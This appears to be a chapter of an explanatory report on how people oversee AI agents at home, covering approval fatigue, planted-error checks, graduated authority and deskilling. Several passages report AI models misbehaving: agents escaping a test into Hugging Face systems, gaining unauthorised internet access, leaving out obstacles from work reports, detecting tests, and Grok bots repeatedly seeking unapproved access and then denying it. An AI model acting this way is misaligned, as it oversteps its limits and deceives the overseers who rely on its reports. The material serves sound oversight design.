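The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same design for several tasks, shows both patterns:

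| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If they are right, that is another reason to leave personal messages to the resident. If the agent is better than she is at comparing invoices with quotes, her second opinion on every invoice could make the results slightly worse.

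Most of that research predates current AI, and the overall loss is not entirely stable. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, notes that the analysis found no overall loss or gain when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger update, found the loss again for generative AI. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again beat people alone, this time by 0.53. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35.

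The update also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had tested a fixed division of work, too few to show a clear benefit. The newer finding is still a correlation, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. But it fits Bainbridge's account, since someone who does part of the job has a reason to pay attention to it. Explanations from the AI are a less certain remedy. They made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

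As with the agent's own record, average accuracy is a poor measure of how well rare frauds are caught. Stopping one fraud would make up for wrongly rejecting several good invoices, but the vigilance research gives no reason to assume a reviewer would notice it.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) criticizes governments for assuming that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He examined 41 documents on human oversight, including 23 passed or proposed laws. They generally present human involvement as a safeguard, but he found that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. As a result, he argues, oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the junior employee who approved the result. A legal duty of human oversight is therefore a safeguard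 only to the extent that evidence shows the overseers can perform it.

Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public review and approval before using it. He doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone. The process would take time, and a strict demand for evidence could keep out an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist. For decisions about benefits or bail, the delay is worth it, because a bad system can harm thousands of people before anyone corrects it. A family doesn't need a public hearing, but it can also test whether the daughter notices bad requests before relying on her to stop them.

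### Approving plans instead of steps

The best figures on how people handle routine approval requests come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask permission before running commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. By June 2026, almost half of the people using the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and 62% of users had either bypassed the permission system or told it to stop asking about a type of command.

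If 97% of requests were harmless, an attentive user would approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. Users of the same product reject 39% of the work plans Claude presents, which is more telling.

An automated check now reviews the agent's actions by default for most Anthropic customers. In the company's tests, this check stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did, but Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

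Users may object to plans more often because a plan is about what they want, which they know better than the agent does. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, since the work hasn't started. The gap between 39% and 3% suggests that people read plans, but many of the rejections were probably matters of taste, so it does not show that people are thirteen times better at spotting danger in a plan.

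Programmers already divide decisions along these lines. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and label who made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, so a person who had to approve every action would get about ten approval requests per instruction.

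For the boiler invoice, the resident could approve one plan: "Pay the engineer £180 on Friday, to the account we used in March, if the amount matches his quote." She knows whether the engineer came and whether the radiators are warm, but she has no useful opinion on which email the agent opens first. Approving the plan is safe only if fixed rules keep the agent from departing from it, and a plan like "deal with the boiler bill" is too vague to enforce this way.

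Judging a plan also takes some knowledge of the subject. In the same data, sessions in which the person appeared to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. The comparison accounted for the type and value of the work, but people were not randomly assigned to tasks, and a model rated their expertise. The resident is an expert on her own home, but if the agent proposed moving her pension, she would need an adviser to read that plan with her.

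Plans are one of four things a person can be asked to check, and a household can choose which of the four to check for each kind of decision.

| What the person checks | What speaks for it | What can go wrong | Where it suits the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | It can stop a mistake before any harm, and it shows the family how a new agent behaves | The number of questions soon makes approval a habit | The first weeks with a new agent; any transfer to a new account |
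| The plan | She judges goals, which she knows about, and answers once for many steps | The agent departs from the plan, or the plan is too vague to judge | The weekly shop, a repair, a day's cleaning |
| Exceptions | Her attention goes to a few unusual cases | The agent fails to recognise an unusual case, so she never sees it | Bills above the cap, a changed account number |
| A sample afterwards | It causes no delay, and she can choose a quiet hour | The harm has already happened | Usual bills, filing, putting things away |

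Checking a sample is good at revealing an agent that often goes wrong and poor at finding rare mistakes. If a share e of actions are wrong and the daughter checks n of them at random, her chance of seeing at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

A supervisor who checks a sample of 20 actions has an 88% chance of seeing a mistake if 10% of the actions are wrong, but only an 18% chance if 1% are. A sample is therefore unlikely to catch a single large fraud. But it does include cases the agent didn't flag as exceptions, which a supervisor who approves only exceptions would not see.

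### Signs of empty approval

A family or company can check an agent's records to see whether human approval has any effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes that banks classify an agent by its approval log instead of its settings. If the settings require a person to approve every important action but the log shows automatic acceptance, the bank would class the agent with those that handle the whole task and ask for help only when uncertain. The log shows whether the person has real authority or only the formal authority that the settings give them.

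Approval speed is the easiest sign to measure. Nobody can compare an invoice with a quote in three seconds, so a long run of three-second approvals shows that the reviewer isn't comparing them. Slow approvals are weaker evidence that she is checking, since she may have left the request open while doing something else.

The rates of rejection and editing are harder to interpret. If a reviewer has changed nothing in 500 requests, either the agent is excellent or the reviewer isn't reading them. Someone has to check a sample of the approved requests thoroughly to find out which. A falling rejection rate could likewise mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has got tired.

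Planted errors give the most direct evidence of whether a reviewer catches mistakes. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically inserting wrong requests, counting how many the reviewer catches, and having the software intercept any she approves so that they do no harm. One such request could be a bill with two digits of the account number swapped. The errors must resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches an absurd request for £9 million may still miss a forged invoice.

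Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, since the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Her objection is weaker for an occasional test if the reviewer has agreed to it and the software reveals it immediately afterwards, because the reviewer can then tell the planted mistakes from the agent's own. It is still a reason to keep the tests few and to use them to redesign the job rather than to punish the reviewer.

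### A carer with 60 requests a day

Suppose a home-care company has a carer supervise the machines in 12 homes, including the resident's. The machines in each home send her about five requests a day, or about 60 in total. She has half an hour for them between visits, which leaves 30 seconds each, but a proper check takes about two minutes. These numbers are invented, but a company could collect the real ones.

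In 20 working days, she handles 1,200 requests. A thorough audit suggests that about 1% of them, or 12, are wrong. The log shows that she typically answers in four seconds and has rejected 18 requests, or 1.5%. A manager who looked only at the rejection rate might be satisfied, since she rejects more requests than are wrong.

The company also plants one extra false request a day, with her agreement, and she catches 5 of the 20. If she catches real errors at the same rate, she stopped 3 of the 12 and let 9 through, and the other 15 requests she rejected were fine. With only 20 tests, her true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, but even at the top of that range she would miss about half. In the act-or-ask formula, q, the chance that the person repeats the machine's mistake, is therefore far higher than a family would guess from knowing how conscientious she is.

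Checking everything properly would take two hours a day. If the company can't pay for that, it can change what reaches her:

| Requests a day | Examples | New arrangement | Her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Usual bills under a cap, papers for the tray, washing powder | The machine acts, and she checks three at random afterwards | 3 minutes |
| 14 | Separate steps in shopping and cleaning | She approves three plans instead | 9 minutes |
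| 6 | A new payee, a changed account number, an unusually large order | She checks each with the documents in front of her | 18 minutes |
| 2 | A missed tablet, a lunch invitation | The first goes to the pharmacist and the second to the resident | None |

She still works for 30 minutes, but she now makes nine decisions beforehand, with three minutes for each. Suppose 8 of the 12 monthly errors are in the unusual requests, 2 in the shopping and cleaning, and 2 in the routine requests. If new planted errors show that she catches three-quarters of the errors in the unusual requests and half of those in the shopping and cleaning, she will stop about 7 errors a month instead of 3.

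The drawback of the change is that she now has about an 8% chance of seeing each routine error, and only after it happens, whereas she used to catch perhaps a quarter of them beforehand. The company can accept this only if the caps are low and the actions are easy to reverse. It should also move any type of request out of the routine group if a sample contains a serious mistake.

The carer needs both the time and the power to refuse. If the company counts her rejections as delays, or a family complains whenever she holds up a purchase, she will learn to approve. The company should also put in writing that it is responsible for errors in the requests it chose not to show her. If she still misses most of the planted errors after the change, reminding her again to concentrate is unlikely to help. The company could instead halve the number of homes she covers, or have the families, not the agents,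 make all payments to new accounts.

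## Widening or withdrawing a machine's authority

A home-care company that has families make every payment to a new account themselves doesn't have to keep that rule permanently. It may be reasonable to give the software agent more freedom after a year of good suggestions, or less after one bad week. The family needs a way to make either change that doesn't depend on how they feel about the machine.

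### Starting with advice

On the first day, nobody knows how well the agent will handle this resident's post, so the safest start is to give it no power to act. It reads each bill and recommends paying, refusing or ringing someone, and the resident makes any payment herself through her bank's app. A bad recommendation does little harm if she or her daughter catches it. Her daughter notes whether each recommendation was right, which builds a record of how well the agent does this job in this home.

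Next, the agent can take actions that are easy to reverse, within stated conditions. For example, it could schedule a payment of up to £10 for the following day, to a payee she has used before. The family can then relax one condition at a time, by raising the amount, allowing a new kind of payee or shortening the delay. If they raised the limit and allowed new payees in the same week, and mistakes followed, they would not know which change to undo.

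Bara's rule is that an AI moves up a tier only on evidence from the tier below. He suggests at least three work cycles before the AI produces work for full review, five more before people check only a sample, and eight more before it works alone within limits. The error rate must stay below the tier's threshold, with no critical errors, and the team must have enough time and people for the checking the next tier requires. These minimums don't specify how many individual decisions a cycle should contain.

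### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent makes n payments without a mistake. If its true failure rate is f and the payments are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

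f ≈ 3/n.

After 300 payments without a failure, the family can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. For a £1,000 payment, the act-or-ask formula gave a failure-rate limit of 0.05% if the resident never errs. To be equally confident that the agent meets that limit, the family would need 3/0.0005 = 6,000 trials without a failure, which is ten years of the resident's payment requests. A single failure raises the requirement to about 9,500 trials, because the upper bound on the failure rate after one failure in n trials is roughly 4.7/n.

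A machine needs fewer clean trials when less is at stake. The limit on its error rate is h/C, where h is the cost of an interruption and C the cost of a mistake, so it needs 3C/h clean trials. If an interruption costs 50p, that means six clean trials for every pound a mistake would cost.

| Most that a mistake can cost | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 600 requests a year |
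|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 5% | 60 | Five weeks |
| £50 | 1% | 300 | Six months |
| £150 | 0.33% | 900 | 18 months |
| £1,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 | Ten years |

A low cap therefore makes the necessary evidence practical to collect, as well as limiting the loss. While the agent pays bills of up to £10, it can keep recommending what to do with larger ones, and those recommendations count as evidence for the £50 step. Small payments alone would be poor evidence for that step because fraudsters usually want larger sums. Most households get fewer large bills than small ones, so the times in the table are minimums.

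If the resident errs 2% of the time, the limit for a £1,000 payment rises to 2.05%, and about 150 trials without an error would support it. Showing that a machine is no worse than a fallible person is much easier than showing that it is almost perfect. But the comparison works only if her 2% and the agent's record are based on the same sort of request.

Bara's cycles look short by this measure. If the family treats a month as a cycle, eight cycles include about 400 requests. For the tier where people check only a sample, Bara suggests starting at 20%, or 80 requests. If all 80 are clean, they support a limit of just under 4% on the error rate. People check less of a machine's work as its authority grows, so evidence builds up more slowly. Something similar happens in Bara's invented scenario, where the two pieces of work the team sampled were fine but an error turned up in a third that nobody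 had sampled. The team then raised its sampling rate from 15% to 25%.

### What cancels the record

The 3/n bound rests on three assumptions, any of which can suddenly become false: future cases resemble past ones, the machine has not changed, and somebody noticed every failure.

The provider may replace the model that runs the agent. A new model is usually better on average, but it can be worse at something the family relies on. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. Its safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that both did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A family that had learned to trust the old agent's reports would have had no warning of this. After an update, the daughter could have the new version make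 recommendations on the last 300 requests, whose right answers she already knows. If it gets them all right, the table supports a £50 cap until more evidence comes in.

When a robot moves to a new home, part of its record no longer applies. Suppose it has carried 1,000 cups across a carpeted bungalow without a spill, and the resident moves to a flat with a glass door, where her great-grandson visits. The robot can probably still grip a cup as well as before, but its record in the bungalow doesn't show that it can cross the new room safely. The same problem can arise without a move, for instance when the resident starts using a walking frame.

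The bound does not hold under deliberate manipulation, because it assumes that cases arrive more or less at random, whereas a fraudster looks for a message that works and sends it again. Six thousand honest bills are no evidence of how the agent will handle that message. If the message fools one copy of the agent, it will probably fool the copies in thousands of other homes. Attempts by friendly testers to trick the agent are better evidence of its resistance to fraud than a long record without incidents.

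A capable model may also detect that it is being tested. Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. If a system behaves better when tested, its clean test record overstates how well it behaves in use. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities, calls for evaluations that stay reliable despite this problem. A household has a slight advantage over a laboratory because it can check payments made in ordinary use against the bank statement weeks later.

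### Capability and dependability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task METR expects it to complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean the agent runs unattended for 16 hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks and fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time.

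In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more for 50% success. For 80% success the figure was about 3 hours. On the fitted curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are

(H/t)ᵏ,

where H is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 16 hours, odds of 4 to 1 at 3 hours imply that k is about 0.83. The same curve can then give the horizon for other levels of reliability.

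| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |
| 99.95% | About 6 seconds |

The figures in the last two rows are not reliable estimates, because METR's tests contain far too few runs to measure a failure rate of one in 2,000 and the curve may have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the systems. But the rows still illustrate how a system that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two days may be unfit to send one large payment unchecked.

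METR cautions that its tasks come from software work and that readings above 16 hours are unreliable because the tests contain too few tasks that long. Paying a bill takes the resident two minutes, well inside any of these horizons, but the horizons don't measure how well the agent resists somebody trying to rob her.

METR revised the measure in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and the models are improving fastest under what Moor would call clear standards. They did poorly on tasks where no program can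 check the answer. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Some critics think even the 80% figures overstate what the machines can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI published about work inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's AI could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. The size of the gap is uncertain because four months is a short period and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. One would expect a gap in this direction, though, because real work includes vague instructions and missing files that test designers tend to remove.

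### How people widen authority in practice

Few people count a machine's successes and failures before they trust it. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much freedom people gave Claude Code. According to The Decoder, new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, according to the copy of the study in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The Decoder considers this difference small, but it still suggests that many experienced users had switched from approving steps in advance to watching the agent and stopping it when it went wrong. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt.

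The study can't show that the extra trust was deserved. People who had bad experiences probably gave up long before their 750th session, which would leave the satisfied users. Anthropic also points out that the product requires approval of each action by default, so part of the rise may be people eventually changing that setting.

Anthropic concludes that people give models less latitude than the models could handle, and cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. A programmer who can run the tests and discard bad code may reasonably accept an agent that fails half the time. The resident can't undo a payment, so the gap between what the agent can do and what she lets it do is mostly sensible caution.

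### Driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless cars are the best-documented case of people delegating a complex and dangerous task. Waymo, a sister company of Google, widened the cars' authority slowly. It first ran cars with a safety driver, then cars with nobody at the wheel in one suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, where it opened the driverless service to the public in 2020. It later expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles, and began offering motorway rides to the general public only in November 2025. Each step changed the place, the type of road or who could ride, and the company could return to the previous step if the results were bad.

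A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have in the same areas. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, and Waymo reported similar results.

Deaths are rare enough that the 3/n rule still limits what a fleet's record can show. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated for the RAND Corporation in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. With no deaths in 127 million miles, it could show only that its rate was no higher than 2.4 per 100 million, more than twice the human rate. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars,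 has made this objection for years.

There are also doubts about the comparison itself. Waymo supplies both the analysis and much of the data, although American regulators require it to report crashes. People often don't report minor collisions, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing from the human figures. Those figures also include drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. These points could shrink the advantage but are unlikely to remove one as large as 85%.

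Waymo's record with school buses in Austin, Texas, is a better reason for caution. By early December 2025, the school district had counted at least 19 times that school year when a Waymo car illegally passed a bus that had stopped for children. Some of these happened after Waymo had changed its software to fix the fault. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were traveling, and Waymo declined, though it later recalled the software. The cars' excellent average performance had hidden a rare but serious kind of mistake, and the district that found it had no power to restrict the conditions in which the cars operated. State regulators do have that power. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian.

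### Authority withdrawn in 2026

OpenAI withdrew authority from its own systems several times in 2026. In July its agents, which were supposed to stay inside a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. In September a research model gained limited internet access without authorisation. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and started again on 1 October with internet access cut off. The models came back under narrower operating conditions, which is how a withdrawal should end if the cause may still be there.

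In the same weeks, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to the scope of its tasks, according to Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives a second reason, that the company was unhappy with the model's reports to users about its work.

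OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tightened the default limits on help with cybersecurity and, before using the model more widely inside the company, built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. The omissions in the model's reports are a concern because they resemble the second reason for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI says it is investigating their cause.

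These decisions show that a company can hold back a valuable product for safety reasons. They also depended heavily on one company's judgement, since OpenAI decided both when to stop and when to restart. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards and found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that California sued the company in November, alleging that it had lost control of agents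 at least 80 times and missed warnings before the July attack.

IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that American banks had begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts, even when a customer had given the agent her login details. By November several banks were also restricting agents they had built themselves. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* lists shorter running times, fewer permissions, and keeping passwords and records out of the agents' reach. None of these banks had suffered an incident like those in the title. They cut back because another organisation's agents had shown that similar limits could fail, which is a good reason to restrict one's own agents before they cause an incident.

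### When to withdraw authority, and who decides

A machine's authority should be widened slowly and withdrawn quickly, because a failure is much stronger evidence than a success. Suppose the family has accepted a failure rate of 0.05% and the agent sends one of its first 100 payments to the wrong person. An agent that met the limit would have only about a 5% chance of failing that early. But 100 payments without a failure would be very weak evidence that the agent met the limit, since an agent that failed 1% of the time, 20 times the limit, would still have a 37% chance of making them all correctly.

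Bara's rules have the same asymmetry. An AI moves down at once after a critical error, after two cycles in a row above the error threshold, or when the team can no longer check its work. Any team member can order the move without approval. The table adapts these rules to the household and adds triggers suggested by the events of 2026.

| Trigger | What changes | Who can invoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the wrong person | The agent only gives advice | Resident, daughter, carer or bank |
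| The agent does something outside its authority, even if no harm follows | The agent only gives advice | Resident, daughter, carer or provider |
| Its report leaves out or contradicts something on the bank statement | Someone checks the last month's actions before it pays again | Whoever reads the statement |
| The sample shows too many errors two months in a row | Back one stage | Whoever checks the sample |
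| Nobody has had time to check the sample | Back one stage | The person who should have checked it |
| The model, the home or her health changes | Back one stage until a retest | Daughter or carer; the provider must announce updates |
| A message appears to be manipulating the agent | All its payments stop | Anyone, or an automatic rule at the bank |

An agent that acts outside its authority should go back to giving advice, even if the action was harmless, because a limit has failed and the next such action may do harm. This applies even if the agent acted to help someone, for example by paying a neighbour's overdue bill because the resident would probably have wanted it to.

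Letting any one person reduce the agent's authority will produce some false alarms. If a false alarm leads to 50 extra questions at 50p each, it costs £25, whereas one bad payment could cost £1,000. Taking a decision away from the agent gives it back to the resident, so the daughter would not gain control over her mother by using this power. Restoring authority should require both the resident's agreement and a review of the record by someone other than the person who wants it restored.

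The stop must work without the agent's cooperation. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes two xAI assistants that made 31 unapproved attempts in five days to reach work email, calendars and other services. One user had turned down the bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and the bot had promised to stop offering. The attempts resumed the next morning, and the bot later denied making them. xAI attributed the attempts to a built-in feature that checks for new information in the background. A separate gateway, which required a person's approval for each request, blocked all 31. The resident's equivalent is a control in her bank's app that cancels the agent's access. It is also worth telling the agent to stop paying, but she shouldn't rely on that.

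Stopping a machine can do harm, so whoever withdraws its authority has to arrange what happens next. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* reports that banks are testing backup processes for lending and fraud detection in case they have to shut an agent down. A household robot holding a kettle should put it down before switching off. If a family unplugs a resident's pill dispenser, the pharmacist has to arrange the pills that same day. If an agent that pays bills is stopped, somebody must remember to pay the electricity bill it would have paid on Friday.

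## What changes when people come to depend on the machine

If the family stops the software agent the day before an electricity bill is due, the resident can pay it only if she still knows the account, the password and the usual amount. She knows all three in the agent's first month. Four years later she may know none of them, although the agent works exactly as it did before. The agent's record of correct payments can't show this loss because it covers only the agent's performance. The risk can also grow because thousands of other households have delegated the same task.

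### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

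| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the AI caused this, about one patient in 17 went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

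The study was observational, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme during it, on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, who may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for every difference. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers also had no figures for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how many adenomas they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

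The last row of the table is puzzling because doctors using AI found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier. The loss of skill may have cancelled out the AI's help. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would also explain part of the fall in detection in unassisted examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted work had already declined. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in those trials had used AI before.

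Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before the period, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate after AI use differed significantly from its rate before. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year Japanese study that also found no decline, although it covered a single centre and the research team included developers of the AI system.

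These results do not refute the Polish study, because the Norwegian researchers tested doctors after the AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced doctors in the Norwegian study gained nothing from the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so their improvement could have hidden a loss.

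A temporary drop in effort would fit both sets of results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found such a drop in a randomised experiment with 354 people. Some solved fraction problems with an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used AI did worse and skipped more problems, even though there was no penalty for a wrong answer. They are very unlikely to have forgotten fractions so quickly. The experiment shows that help can reduce effort soon afterwards, but it didn't test the effects of years of help.

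In the household, a loss of skill would change the result of the act-or-ask formula. Suppose the resident's error rate rises from 2% to 5% because she has not looked at a bill for two years. Under the formula, the agent should then make a £1,000 payment without asking if its chance of error is at most 5.05%, up from 2.05%. The agent gets more freedom although it has not improved, and she gets even less practice. That may be right for today's payment, but when the family sets the agent's authority for the next few years, it should use the error rate she would have with regular practice.

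The family needs to preserve a skill only when someone would need it before anyone could relearn it or hire a person who has it. The resident can forget how to programme the thermostat, for example, because an engineer can do it next week.

### Shared errors

Suppose a woman applies to ten employers for a job she could do well, and each employer's screening process wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the ten processes err independently, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same software and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is one in ten.

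In both cases, suitable applicants receive one wrong rejection on average. An employer that audits its own screening would find a 10% error rate either way, and that figure would not show that some people had been rejected by every employer.

Many recruiters share the same prejudices, such as those about a foreign name or a gap in employment, so their decisions are not fully independent and the one-in-ten-billion figure is a best case. But even a little variety helps a great deal. If nine employers share the software and the tenth uses an independent method with the same error rate, the chance of ten rejections falls from one in ten to one in 100.

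Shared software can also leave the employers worse off, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In a small version of their model, two employers each hire one of three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either employer. The employers choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its own ranking. With human recruiters, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's relative probability by 0.5. The software is slightly more accurate, so it multiplies the relative probability by 0.46 instead. The table gives the average value of one employer's hire.

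| | The other employer uses its own recruiters | The other employer uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| This employer uses its own recruiters | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| This employer uses the software | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each employer does better with the software, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each gets 2.236, less than the 2.241 they would get if both kept their recruiters. The employer that hires second has to take the next name on the ranking the first has already used, so one mistake in the ranking can affect both hires, whereas separate recruiters would have provided a second opinion.

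The loss is only about 0.25%, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. But overall welfare can stay almost the same while the losses fall on fewer people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that training several systems on the same data consistently made them more likely to fail the same people, while building them on the same general-purpose model gave mixed results. An employer that wants variety therefore has to ask what data each product was trained on, because two brands trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

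Shared errors also weaken a household's emergency plans as more people buy the same machine. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. If the resident's pill dispenser fails, the pharmacist can fill a tray by hand that afternoon, but can't do that for 400 customers whose dispensers all received the same bad update overnight.

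### Arrangements that change around the machine

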